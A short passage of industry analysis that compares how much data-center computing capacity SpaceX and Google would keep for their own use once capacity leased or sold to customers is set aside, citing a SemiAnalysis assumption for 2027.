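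The capacity that SpaceX has yet to rent out matters far more to the comparison than the capacity it has already leased. If it adds 10 GW in 2027 and customers take half, as SemiAnalysis assumes, other companies would be using more than 5 GW at the end of the year, including existing leases. SpaceX would have less than 8 GW for itself. Google's total would also shrink if it left out capacity used by customers, since about half of Google's machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business. But Google would keep the capacity that runs Search, YouTube and Gmail, while SpaceX has no business of that size to fill its own data centers.
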